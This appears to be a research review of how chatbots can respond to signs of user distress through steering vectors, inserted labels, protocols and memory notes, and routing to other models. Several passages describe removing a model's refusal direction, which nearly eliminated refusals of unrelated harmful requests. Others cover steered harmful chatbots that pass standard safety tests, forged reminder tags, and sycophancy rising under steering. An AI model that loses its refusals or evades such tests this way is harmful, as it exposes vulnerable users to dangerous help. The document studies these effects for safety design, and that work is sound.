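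Relationship-seeking settings improved people's mood right after a conversation by about 2.5 points, but this effect shrank over the month. Four weeks of use did not discernibly improve psychosocial health. People who talked about emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. The people who talked about emotional topics did about as well as people who had only one session, so the conversations may have replaced something more useful without doing direct harm. This last comparison is weaker because the researchers did not randomize people between the two trials.

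Attachment peaked at a steering strength of 0.5 and was lower at 1, perhaps because people found the strongest setting off-putting. This is the most awkward result for a control loop. If a system detected growing attachment in a user whose chatbot was set to 1 and reduced the strength to 0.5, attachment could increase. A decision rule that reversed any change that made the signal worse would then return the strength to 1 and never try the lower strengths that might have helped.

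Current chatbots may be less relationship-seeking than the level at which attachment peaks. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models and estimated that the median model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as Llama steered at a strength of 0.28. At that level, making a model slightly more relationship-seeking should increase attachment, and making it slightly less so should reduce it.

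At the end of the trial, participants could choose to say goodbye to the chatbot. Of those who did, 15.8% felt worse afterward at the cold extreme (a strength of −1), compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other strengths.

Each participant's steering strength stayed the same for the whole month, so these trials tested the control mechanism but not adjusting it to the user's state. No participant experienced a warm chatbot suddenly turning cold, as someone might if a monitor flagged them as dependent. People have reportedly become distressed when companion apps changed or went offline, so a sudden change could hurt the users it was meant to protect. The participants were also a sample of the general population, and people in a crisis may react differently.

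### Unintended effects

Steering toward one trait often changes others. As Kirk and colleagues increased the steering strength for relationship-seeking from −1.5 to 1.5, the model's score on tests of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, rose from 36.9% to 88.6%. A developer who made a chatbot warmer for a lonely user could also make it more likely to agree when she says her friends are against her. Scores on most tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed within 2–5% of the unsteered model at strengths between −1 and 1, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

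A vector can also affect refusals even if it seems unrelated to them. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) describe work by another team that steered models along two basic dimensions of emotion, pleasantness and intensity. This let the team control refusals and sycophancy. A vector meant only to lighten the mood could in principle weaken the refusals that stop a model from describing methods of suicide. Developers should therefore repeat the safety tests for every vector, at every strength the decision rule can select.

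Some vectors do not produce the trait they are named after. In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (October 2026), Kuli tried to change the tone of Moshi, a speech model that can listen and talk at the same time. He made mean-difference vectors for four emotions from recordings of ten speakers, then scored the resulting speech with a separate classifier. The table covers speech with a fixed script, so only the delivery could vary.

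| Vector | Score for the intended emotion | Score of real speech with that emotion | Highest-scoring other emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sad | 0.65 | 0.45 | Happy, 0.04 |
| Happy | 0.48 | 0.63 | Surprise, 0.28 |
| Angry | 0.18 | 0.72 | Happy, 0.33 |
| Surprise | 0.14 | 0.46 | Happy, 0.46 |

Only the "sad" vector fully reached its target, while "angry" and "surprise" both came out mostly as happy. The vectors also made the speech harder to understand. A transcription program got 24% of the words wrong without steering, 51% with "sad" and 72% with "surprise".

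A probe on the model's activations could tell angry from surprised recordings with up to 92.5% accuracy, but the steering vectors for "happy", "angry" and "surprise" pointed in nearly the same direction. The "angry" vector from half of the speakers was almost as similar to the other half's "surprise" vector (0.60) as to their "angry" vector (0.65). A developer can compare vectors this way before generating any speech, and could have predicted here which ones would fail.

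Removing half of what the vectors had in common made "angry" the strongest emotion for the "angry" vector but made the "surprise" vector worse. Kuli did not test a calm or soothing voice, which a system for distressed users would probably need.

Steering with several vectors at once makes it harder to keep the text coherent. In *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction*, Chia, Wong and Pan (2026) built harmful chatbots to study harmful behavior without waiting months for it to develop. They steered three small models toward up to eight traits, including minimizing distress, reinforcing paranoia and romanticizing attachment to an AI. Steering strongly toward even a single trait made the text incoherent. To combine traits, they kept only the part of each vector that lay along directions in which the model's activations normally vary.

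This helped but did not solve the problem. A language model rated the coherence of replies from 0 to 100. With the settings that expressed the traits most strongly, the average rating over 20-turn conversations fell from 95 to 84 for Llama 8B, from 98 to 63 for Qwen 14B and from 93 to 42 for Qwen 1.5B. Qwen 14B still scored 86 in a test with single messages, so short tests may understate the damage. A developer who combined vectors for calm, warmth and honesty could have the same problem, although lower strengths should do less harm.

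The harmful chatbots also passed a standard safety test. On 520 requests for harmful content, each steered model gave unsafe answers at most 1.4% of the time, and the steered versions of Llama 8B did better than the original. Yet the same model's average score for replies to people in crisis fell from 4.1 to 2.3 out of 5. Chia and colleagues take the test results as evidence that steering left the models' general safeguards intact. But a developer who relied on such a test could approve a chatbot that handles crises badly.

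The team then tried to counteract the steering vectors in Llama with protective system prompts. GPT-4o wrote ten candidates based on the harmful chatbot's typical wording, and an automated search combined and altered the best of them over ten rounds. The resulting prompt raised the score for crisis replies from 2.43 to 2.88, recovering only a small part of the drop caused by steering. On this scale, a reply to a suicidal user scores 3 if it shows some care but omits key steps such as giving a crisis line. Of three general safety prompts, the best reached 2.66 and one made the replies slightly worse.

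## Adding instructions or notes to the model's context

A system can also respond to a wellbeing signal by adding text to the context before the model writes its reply. The model processes this text together with the conversation, but the user usually doesn't see it. The method works with any model that accepts a prompt, so developers can use it even if they can't change the model's activations or temperature. It also lets them describe the reply they want in ordinary words. But the model may misinterpret those words, give them too little weight, or repeat them to the user.

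### Labels, protocols and memories

The added text can be a label with the monitor's classification of the user's state, a protocol with instructions for responding, or a memory of what happened earlier. For example, if the user in the CV case comes back the next day for help with a cover letter, a memory could give the model a record of the earlier conversation.

| Kind of text | Example |
|---|---|
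| Label | "This user may be suicidal." |
| Protocol | "Help with the letter. Then ask one short question about how she is coping, and offer a helpline if she mentions wanting to die." |
| Memory | "Yesterday the user wrote that she had hardly slept all week and didn't see much point in things." |

The developer also has to decide where to put the text. Text at the end of the latest message is close to where the reply begins, and the software can reuse its earlier computations because nothing before the text has changed. If the developer changes the system prompt at the top, the software has to process the whole conversation again.

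A protocol can also stay in the system prompt permanently, with the model itself acting as the monitor. Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), a system prompt from July, includes one for eating disorders. If a user shows signs of disordered eating, Claude should give no specific numbers for diet or exercise in the rest of the conversation, even after the user changes the subject. The prompt also gives Claude a working eating-disorder helpline to use in place of one that has closed, which corrects an outdated fact without retraining the model.

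### Testing labels and protocols on the same posts

*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) compared labels, protocols and steering on the same posts. These were 1,504 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, 1,500 from a self-harm detection dataset, and 243 from X that annotators had marked as self-harm. Eight models replied to each post under four conditions: with a label, a protocol, both, or neither.

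A classifier labeled the Reddit posts, mostly with themes from a psychological theory of suicide, such as loneliness, self-hate or feeling like a burden. In the other two datasets, human annotators had labeled the posts simply as self-harm.

The researchers wrote the protocol with clinicians. It has three levels:

- **Crisis.** The model says plainly that it is concerned, acknowledges the person's distress, and gives the US numbers 911 and 988. It encourages the person to contact someone they trust and ends by asking whether they are safe. The reply should be under about 150 words and contain no advice or coping exercises.
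- **Elevated.** The model responds to what the person shared, asks about their safety and mentions the same numbers. It may suggest one simple coping step.
- **Standard.** The model gives empathetic, practical help and does not raise suicide unless the post calls for it.

When the model also received a label, the label determined the level. In the protocol-only condition, the model received no label, so it had to assess the user's state itself and silently choose a level from written criteria.

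Two judges based on OpenAI's GPT-5-nano scored the replies without information about which model or condition had produced them. One checked for refusals, including replies that only referred the person elsewhere or offered generic sympathy. The other checked for 29 faults, such as overlooking signs of suicide risk, giving inaccurate information, or agreeing with harmful beliefs. The table shows how often replies to Reddit posts had at least one fault.

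| Model | Neither | Label | Protocol | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.4% | 56.7% | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 63.9% | 62.6% | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-4-mini | 49.3% | 59.4% | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 48.8% | 49.9% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.5% | 71.8% | 2.6% | 2.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 51.7% | 64.4% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 26.5% | 26.7% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17.8% | 18.6% | 2.2% | 1.9% |

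On these posts, labels alone made four models clearly worse and none clearly better. They reduced refusals in the models that had refused most, but the models' responses had more faults. Llama's refusals of all kinds fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, and Phi's explicit refusals fell from 9.2% to 1.9%.

On the other two datasets, labels clearly lowered the share of flagged replies in five of 16 comparisons and raised it in three. The largest increase was for Gemma on the posts from X. The share of its replies that overlooked distress fell from 11.9% to 6.2%, but the share with inaccurate information rose from 13.6% to 63.2%. The errors included irrelevant support services and inappropriate advice to escalate.

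The protocol alone clearly reduced flagged replies in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, and the protocol with a label did so in all 24. Both exceptions involved posts from X. On those posts, the protocol alone barely changed Gemini's rate of flagged replies (16.9% without it and 16.5% with it), but adding the label lowered the rate to 2.1%. Perhaps Gemini treated many of these posts as standard when it had to choose the level itself. The label also helped Phi, whose refusal rate on Reddit posts fell to 10.7% with the protocol alone and to 0.7% with both.

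A separate monitor therefore seems most useful when the chatbot would otherwise choose the wrong protocol. But a crude label can make replies worse. In the self-harm detection dataset, the label put every post at the elevated level, whereas a model choosing the level itself could treat the most severe posts as crises. On this dataset, seven of the eight models had slightly more flagged replies with both texts than with the protocol alone.

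Labels may do less harm than the Reddit results suggest, because the prompt that contained them also told the models not to mention them. All four models that got worse did so because they overlooked signs of distress more often. A model that avoids mentioning the label might also avoid the subject of suicide. The prompt with both texts had a similar restriction, but its crisis protocol required the model to express concern openly.

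The crisis protocol's success depends partly on how the judge scored replies. The judge's list contains only faults, so a short reply without advice has little in it to mark down. The checklist in *DistressBench* favors longer replies, so a short reply that follows the protocol could score well with this judge but poorly on *DistressBench*.

Every input was a single public post rather than a conversation, and Goel and colleagues caution that the posts may not represent indirect or gradually developing distress. Clinicians helped validate the AI judges, but nobody measured whether a reply helped the person who wrote the post. The posts came from collections about suicide and self-harm, so the study can't show how the crisis protocol affects someone who is merely tired.

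### Removing refusals without adding a protocol

If refusal were the main problem, a developer could remove it by steering. Goel and colleagues tried this on Phi and Llama, the two models that refused most often. They computed a refusal direction from the difference between each model's activations for 255 harmful and 255 harmless instructions. None of the instructions mentioned suicide or self-harm, but the direction still predicted which posts about those topics each model would refuse. The models may therefore refuse a person who discloses suicidal thoughts through some of the same mechanisms that they use to refuse a request for a weapon.

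The researchers then removed this direction from the activations at every layer and token. They tested each model on all the posts it had refused and an equal number it had answered, so refusal rates were higher than in the full datasets. Explicit refusals fell to at most 0.7% in both models. But the share of flagged replies rose in five of the six combinations of model and dataset and stayed the same in the sixth. On Reddit posts, it rose from 44.7% to 71.4% for Phi and from 48.2% to 71.9% for Llama. The models also named the risk of suicide or self-harm less often.

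Removing the direction also made the models refuse fewer harmful requests unrelated to suicide. Phi's refusal rate fell from 95% to 12%, and Llama's from 87% to 2%.

The protocol also moved the models' activations away from refusal. To find out how much of its benefit came from that movement, the researchers measured its average size and applied it without the protocol. They also reversed it while the protocol was in the context. These are the results for Phi on Reddit posts:

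| Condition | Refusals of all kinds | Replies that name the risk | Flagged replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 35.3% | 49.8% | 44.7% |
| Refusal direction removed | 18.6% | 38.4% | 71.4% |
| Protocol's movement applied, no added text | 15.2% | 50.0% | 57.4% |
| Label and protocol | 1.7% | 100% | 2.9% |
| Label and protocol, movement reversed | 10.5% | 99.8% | 3.7% |

Applying the movement without the protocol reduced refusals, but more replies had faults. Reversing the movement with the protocol present brought back some refusals but hardly changed the share of flagged replies. Most of the protocol's benefit for Phi must therefore have come from something other than suppressing refusal. The test was less informative for Llama, because random changes of the same size reduced its refusals about as much.

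### Why recognizing the state is not enough

A label may change a model's estimate of suicide risk, but it does little to determine which kind of reply the model gives. The training data includes refusals, helpline referrals, forum posts, sympathetic letters and medical advice, all of which can follow a mention of suicide. The crisis protocol narrows the choice by specifying what to include, in what order, and what to leave out.

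Other experiments found a similar gap. The models Arnaiz-Rodriguez tested could recognize crises that they answered badly. The models Rein and colleagues tested often picked the better reply only when given a specific criterion.

Goel and colleagues also traced which internal concepts contributed to 20 inattentive replies by three very small models. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, concepts related to distress contributed to hedging and negation. In Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, suicide-related cues led to concepts of depression, which then contributed to apologies and the formatting of a forum post. These results fit the idea that recognizing a risk and composing a reply are separate steps, but the researchers present the analysis as exploratory, and 20 replies are too few to establish that idea.

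In the CV case, "this user may be suicidal" would be a poor note even if it were correct, because the model might replace the CV with a page of generic sympathy or invent a support service. A better note would be "finish the CV and ask about the sleepless week."

### Notes from earlier conversations

A protocol can't help if the evidence that it's needed is in a conversation the model can no longer access. OpenAI tried to solve this in May 2026 with safety summaries, short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited but unspecified time. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a summary, how much of the past it should include, and how long ChatGPT should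 consider it.

OpenAI tested the update on difficult scenarios in which the danger became clear only across several conversations. With GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, safe responses increased by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI did not publish the rates before or after the update. If 39% is a relative increase, ChatGPT responded safely in at most 72% of the suicide and self-harm tests before the update, because a higher rate would have risen above 100%.

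OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT to use such context more carefully, so the gains can't be credited to the summaries alone. In long single conversations, where the earlier messages were presumably still in context, safe responses rose by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. In ordinary chats, people showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries.

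Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factuality. The factuality average could hide serious errors, because it would be the same whether most summaries had small inaccuracies or 83.5% scored 5 and 16.5% scored 1. It also doesn't show whether summaries missed old warning signs or recorded ones that never happened, which are very different mistakes.

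OpenAI reports no test of how a wrong summary affects later replies, so the effects can only be inferred. Suppose a novelist asks about an overdose for a chapter, and the summary records that she was asking for herself. When she later asks how long a common painkiller stays in the body, ChatGPT might withhold the answer and express concern for her safety. A summary could also be out of date if the user has recovered from the crisis it describes.

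A wrong note can do more damage than a single false alarm because it can affect several conversations. In the earlier example, an unnecessary banner has a harm of 1 and a miss has a harm of 99, so the threshold is 1%. If a mistaken note causes as much annoyance as an unnecessary banner in each of ten conversations, its harm is 10, and the threshold for writing it rises to 10 / (10 + 99), or about 9%. Using notes only in high-risk situations reduces this harm, as does deleting them after a short time.

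Wrong notes could also reinforce themselves. If a note makes ChatGPT more cautious and the user reacts irritably, the next summary might seem to confirm the first. One precaution would be to write each summary from the user's own words, without giving the summarizing model the earlier notes or the chatbot's expressions of concern.

Users have limited control over this process. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, turning off memory or personalization does not turn off safety features that use context from earlier conversations. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* explains that the same applies to temporary chats, which stay out of the user's history. This prevents a person planning suicide from switching the protection off, but users could still be allowed to read a summary and dispute it. Participants who tried Chen and colleagues' dashboard wanted to do this with much less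 sensitive information, such as their age and education.

### The reminders in long Claude conversations

In 2025, Anthropic added reminders to the end of the user's message in long conversations on Claude.ai because Claude might forget its instructions as a conversation grew, according to the November 2025 version of Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026). Claude was to follow the reminders where they were relevant and otherwise continue as normal. Anthropic also has other reminders, some of which appear when a classifier flags a message.

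The reminder for long conversations combined style rules with mental health instructions. It told Claude not to open with praise, to avoid most emojis, and to point out flaws in dubious theories. It also told Claude to watch for signs of mania, psychosis or loss of contact with reality and to raise any concerns openly. The text was therefore mostly a protocol, but it was triggered by the length of the conversation rather than by evidence about the user. Many long conversations are about code or a novel, so most of the users who triggered it were probably well.

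Some users noticed the change immediately. Fitzgerald, in *The Long Conversation Problem*, complained that Claude turned abruptly from a collaborator into a critic. He could read the reminder in Claude's reasoning log, including the instruction to look for symptoms of mental illness. He quotes another user who said that every long conversation eventually became a discussion of how annoying the reminders were. The same text went to everyone, but a person who came across it mid-conversation could easily take it as a judgment of their mental health.

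Fitzgerald also claims that the reminders caused serious psychological harm, but he provides no data. His article is good evidence that the mechanism was visible and that some people hated the reminders. It can't show how many people hated them, or whether they helped anyone who was losing touch with reality. Measuring any benefit would take a randomized comparison.

Without such a comparison, people can easily blame the wrong cause. Fortune's *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (2026) describes another unwelcome habit that looked like concern for users' wellbeing, and nobody, including Anthropic, seemed to fully understand why it occurred. Inserted text could explain a sudden change in a chatbot's manner, but the habit might also come from training.

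Anthropic does not appear to have answered the complaints publicly, and the reminder was still part of Claude's instructions in July 2026. The November 2025 system prompt already stated that reasonable disagreement with Claude does not count as detachment from reality. By July, Anthropic was also telling Claude to raise concerns kindly and not to review the conversation or its own earlier behavior in the reply. These instructions address problems like those users described, but Anthropic has not said whether the complaints prompted them.

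Fitzgerald wants safety mechanisms to operate out of sight, but he also wants clear information about changes and a chance to consent to them. These demands are hard to reconcile, and hiding a mechanism can also anger people. In June, Willison (2026) reported an outcry over a different safeguard, which limited Claude's help with developing advanced language models without notifying the user. Anthropic apologized and made that safeguard visible. Briefly explaining to the public when reminders appear, and making their wording less suspicious, might satisfy both groups better than hiding them.

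### Tone, fading and conflicting instructions

An inserted note has to overcome a model's tendency to stay consistent with its earlier replies. Anthropic tested this by having its models continue real conversations in which users had expressed suicidal thoughts or other mental-health struggles. Older Claude models had sometimes handled these conversations badly. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 73% for Sonnet 4.5 and 36% for the older Opus 4.1. The tests included no system prompt and do not show how a reminder would have changed the results.

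A note forceful enough to redirect a conversation that has gone wrong may cause a jarring change if the conversation is going well. A developer could reduce this side effect by adding a mild instruction when the signal first rises and saving the full protocol for when the evidence is stronger. The instruction should also specify what must stay the same. For example, "Keep your present tone and go on helping with the CV" would address the complaint about Claude more directly than a general request for kindness.

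Text can also lose its influence as the conversation continues, or when the user asks for something else. Kirk and colleagues found that simulated users could undo written instructions about a chatbot's manner far more easily than they could undo steering. Repeating a note counters this but adds to the context. A 600-token reminder sent with each of 20 messages takes up 12,000 tokens in total, unless the software keeps only the latest copy.

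Another weakness of repeating text at the end of a user's message is that users can imitate it. Anthropic warns Claude that people may add their own tags and claim they come from the company. It tells Claude that genuine reminders never loosen its restrictions, so Claude should be cautious about any tag that encourages it to act against its values. This protects against a forged note that grants permission to discuss methods of suicide. A forged note that makes Claude stricter could still work, but it would mostly inconvenience the user who wrote it.

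Inserted instructions can contradict the system prompt even when the writers of both want to protect the user. The crisis protocol that Goel and colleagues tested tells the model to describe the 988 line as confidential, but Anthropic's July prompt tells Claude not to make categorical claims about the confidentiality of crisis lines, because the rules vary. The protocol also tells the model to ask whether the person is safe. Anthropic's prompts for Claude Opus 4.5 told Claude not to ask safety assessment questions, but the July prompt doesn't include that instruction.

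A model that receives both a crisis protocol and a system prompt might follow either one, or produce a confused mixture. The developer should decide in advance which takes priority and test the two together, with the same model and in long conversations. A protocol that works alone may fail when the system prompt gives the chatbot a cheerful companion's personality. The protocol may also need local versions, because emergency and crisis numbers such as 911 and 988 differ between countries.

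### When the model mentions the hidden text

A developer may tell the model not to reveal an inserted note, as Goel and colleagues did with their labels. But the user may still discover the note from a reasoning log or from a reply that addresses it instead of her message. If she asks whether the chatbot has been told that she is suicidal, the model must either disobey the developer or deceive her. Either could damage her trust when she most needs to confide in someone.

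Careful wording can limit the harm if a user discovers the note. A user who finds a note reading "possible psychosis, do not disclose" has good reason to feel watched, and the discovery could make matters worse if she already believes others are conspiring against her. She would have less to fear from a note containing what she wrote and an instruction to check how she is doing. Such a note also gives the model a clear task, and the model can acknowledge the note honestly if she asks.

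## Routing the conversation to another model

A system can also respond to a wellbeing signal by having a different model write the reply. The component that chooses the model is called a router. Routing makes sense when a developer has a model that handles distress well but is too slow, expensive or restrictive to use for everyone. The benefit depends on how much better the second model handles distress than the first.

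### How a router works

A router combines a monitor with a decision rule. When a message arrives, the router processes the conversation and picks a model from a fixed list. ChatGPT has had a router since the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI built it to choose between fast chat models and reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI says the choice depends on the context of the conversation, but does not appear to have published how much of the conversation the router takes as input.

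The second model can't reuse the first model's computations because its weights are different, so it has to process the whole transcript again. A long transcript may not fit in its context window. In June 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, the limit was about 16,000 tokens for free users of the fast model and at least 128,000 for paying users who selected the reasoning model themselves. The forty messages in the CV case would probably fit into 16,000 tokens, but in a much longer conversation, the second model might never receive the early remark about losing a job.

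Reprocessing the transcript is also the main expense. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* lists OpenAI's prices for outside developers. GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of three sizes, costs $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest, costs $5 and $30 respectively. Input that the same model has recently processed costs a tenth as much. The table applies these prices to a 20,000-token conversation and a 500-token reply.

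| Who replies | Input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna continues | 0.2 cents | 0.3 cents | 0.5 cents |
| Sol takes over and answers at once | 10 cents | 1.5 cents | 11.5 cents |
| Sol takes over and reasons for 2,000 tokens first | 10 cents | 7.5 cents | 17.5 cents |
| Sol answers the next message too, at once | 1 cent | 1.5 cents | 2.5 cents |

A switch can therefore make one reply 35 times as expensive. This matters little if switches are rare, but a router with many false alarms would add this expense often.

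Delay may be the more serious drawback. If the second model writes 100 tokens a second, 2,000 tokens of reasoning take 20 seconds, and someone who has just written that she doesn't see much point in things may be looking at an empty screen all that time. Ordinary users dislike waiting too. According to *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), the original router raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, and daily user numbers suffered. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* argues that OpenAI should have taught people to wait for better answers, but that is hardly practical in a crisis. Newer models reduce the problem. GPT-6 can start answering while it is still reasoning, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.

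### Whether the second model is better

OpenAI chose to send distressed users to reasoning models because it trains these models with deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before answering. OpenAI said its tests showed that these models follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate.

In independent tests, reasoning has not always made models safer. *SafeRBench* (2025) gave harmful requests to Alibaba's Qwen 3 models, which can answer with reasoning on or off. Reasoning made the medium-sized models safer but the smallest and largest riskier. The largest tended to help whatever the request, and reasoning made its unsafe answers easier to act on. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) tracked how four open-weight models' tendency to refuse changed as they reasoned. That tendency was high at the first token,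 fell during the reasoning and recovered toward the end.

Both studies used harmful requests, but a good crisis reply takes more than refusing. Arnaiz-Rodriguez found that OpenAI's gpt-5-nano replied to crisis messages considerably more safely than the older gpt-4o-mini. But gpt-5-nano also had stronger safety training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. No independent study appears to have given one model the same crisis messages with reasoning on and off, although the experiment would cost little to run.

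The second model could instead be a specialized one. Stamatis and colleagues put 30 questions related to suicide to Ash, their company's mental-health chatbot, and to three GPT-5 models, and counted how often each gave the specific information requested. Ash did so 11% of the time, compared with 54% for GPT-5, 68% for GPT-5.1 and 60% for GPT-5.2. On the five questions clinicians rated high-risk, Ash never gave the information, while GPT-5 did so 34% of the time and GPT-5.1 79%.

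A lower rate of direct answers is not always better. One of the 30 questions comes from a person who reports suicidal thoughts and asks for advice, and a direct answer to it would include a crisis line. Ash gave no direct answers to 20 of the questions, so it may have withheld some harmless or useful information. The rate also jumped from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1. Because a newer version can be more likely to answer risky questions directly, a developer should retest the second model after every update.

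### OpenAI's safety router

On September 2, 2025, OpenAI announced that it would soon route some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5 Thinking. The switch would happen regardless of which model the user had selected.

Users noticed the switching between models on September 27. Some examined the technical data that ChatGPT sends to the browser and found that an undocumented OpenAI model called "gpt-5-chat-safety" was writing some of the replies. The Decoder reported that there seemed to be another hidden model for requests that might be illegal.

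Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded the next day in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. He said OpenAI had started testing a safety router that could temporarily switch conversations on "sensitive and emotional topics" to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for them. The router worked message by message, and ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. Both the trigger and the choice of second model were therefore broader than the announcement had suggested.

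Lex (2025), in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, examined 48 of a user's exchanges with ChatGPT, which the user called "Nexus". Several harmless messages triggered a switch to the safety model, including a contented remark and a question about how Nexus's views differed from the language model's. The selected model answered a plain request to condense the last reply, but the safety model answered the same request when it began with "That's amazing, Nexus".

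Lex overstates this evidence by calling it irrefutable. It comes from a single set of conversations, and the two requests came at different points, so the router may have reacted to something earlier. The analysis shows that the router sometimes switched models when the user gave no sign of distress, but it can't establish how often that happened across ChatGPT.

Paying subscribers were especially angry. Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* that they could not turn the switching off or easily tell when it happened. One complained of "silent overrides" and called the menu for choosing a model "UI theater".

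On October 3, less than a week after Turley's statement, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, its fast model. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, Instant now handled distress as well as GPT-5 Thinking, so ChatGPT would send these conversations to Instant instead, which could help sooner. The change applied to people who had chosen automatic selection or a model without reasoning.

### What changed afterward, and what ChatGPT does now

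Most later changes concerned a different kind of switching, in which ChatGPT moved difficult questions to a reasoning model:

- In November 2025, GPT-5.1 Instant began deciding for itself when to reason, while the automatic setting continued to choose between models, as Willison, in *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*, noted.
- On December 11, OpenAI stopped moving difficult questions to a reasoning model for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* quotes the notice, which mentions only switching "for reasoning".
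- On February 13, 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many of the people who complained about the safety router had been using that model.
- In March, automatic switching to a reasoning model became a setting that paying users could turn off, according to Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026).
- On September 14, the fast setting stopped switching to reasoning by itself, according to AI Toolbox's *What Changed Again on October 7, 2026*.

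Safety switching outlasted at least the first few of these changes, and probably all of them. In mid-October 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* said that for Plus and Pro subscribers, the fast setting would not move complex requests to a higher level of reasoning, but that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety". OpenAI had removed the paragraph containing both statements by November 21. It does not appear to have announced an end to safety switching, so the removal may have been a routine edit.

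As of December 2026, paying users choose how much ChatGPT reasons, and one model, GPT-6 Sol, handles every level except the highest. Free users get a smaller model. ChatGPT probably still switches for safety, but OpenAI's current help page does not mention it, and the company has not published what triggers a switch or which model takes over. Because GPT-6 Sol handles nearly every level, a switch might now increase the amount of reasoning without changing the model.

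### What routing adds when the default model is good

Training changed the case for routing more than any of these product decisions did. On October 27, 2025, OpenAI reported that, in sensitive conversations, ChatGPT now gave 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's guidelines. The table shows the figures behind that claim. The first column compares the updated GPT-5 with the August version in real conversations. The second compares the updated model with GPT-4o, using clinicians' ratings. The last gives the share of replies that met the guidelines in an automated test, before and after the update.

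| Subject | Fewer unsatisfactory replies in real use | Fewer according to clinicians | Automated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusion | 65% | 39% | 27%, then 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77%, then 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 80% | 42% | 50%, then 97% |

The automated tests probably exaggerate the improvement. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company built the tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models handled badly. The old model was therefore bound to score poorly, and a new model with different weaknesses would have scored higher even if it were no better overall.

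The clinicians' ratings are more independent and show a smaller improvement, though over a different model. Pairs of clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71–77% of the time. The 65% reduction for suicide and self-harm in real use can't be credited to retraining alone, because OpenAI attributes it to the new model together with "additional safeguards". The company had been moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones during the same period, so routing may have contributed. None of these figures measures whether users were better off.

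Even so, a simple calculation shows why a better default model leaves less for a router to do. Let *d* be the default model's failure rate in crisis conversations, *s* the second model's failure rate, and *c* the share of crises that the router catches. Then:

overall failure rate = (1 − *c*) × *d* + *c* × *s*

Suppose the default model fails in 23% of cases and the second in 9%, the failure rates in the automated suicide test before and after the update. A router that catches 60% of crises lowers the overall rate from 23% to 14.6%. Retraining the default model lowers it to 9%, including for users the router would have missed. After that, a router helps only if the second model is better still. If the second model fails in 5% of cases, the same router lowers the rate from 9% to 6.6%.

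Routing is still useful where the default model is weak. A company may offer older models that it no longer retrains, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. It may also want a cautious specialist like Ash for people in danger without imposing that caution on a nurse or a novelist. And many apps from outside developers use a model through an API, without the safeguards of the company's own product.

In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the size of that last gap. In March 2026 they asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama the same 30 questions that Stamatis and colleagues used. They asked each question 100 times through the consumer app and 100 times through an API with no system prompt. For the six riskiest questions, the API gave direct answers 24.8% of the time and the apps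 4.6%. For the next five, the rates were 80.1% and 48.4%.

The study can't show how much of the difference comes from routing, because the apps also have system prompts and filters. Some replies counted as indirect were failed web searches. But a developer who builds a companion app on an API can't assume the app will be as cautious as ChatGPT. Sending risky messages to a safer model is one way to make the app more cautious.

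### What a switch costs the user

Switching models just after a user discloses something painful may change the voice of the next reply, which could feel like a rebuff. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, people who had grown attached to the older model complained that the new one was cold. No published trial appears to have tested a sudden switch.

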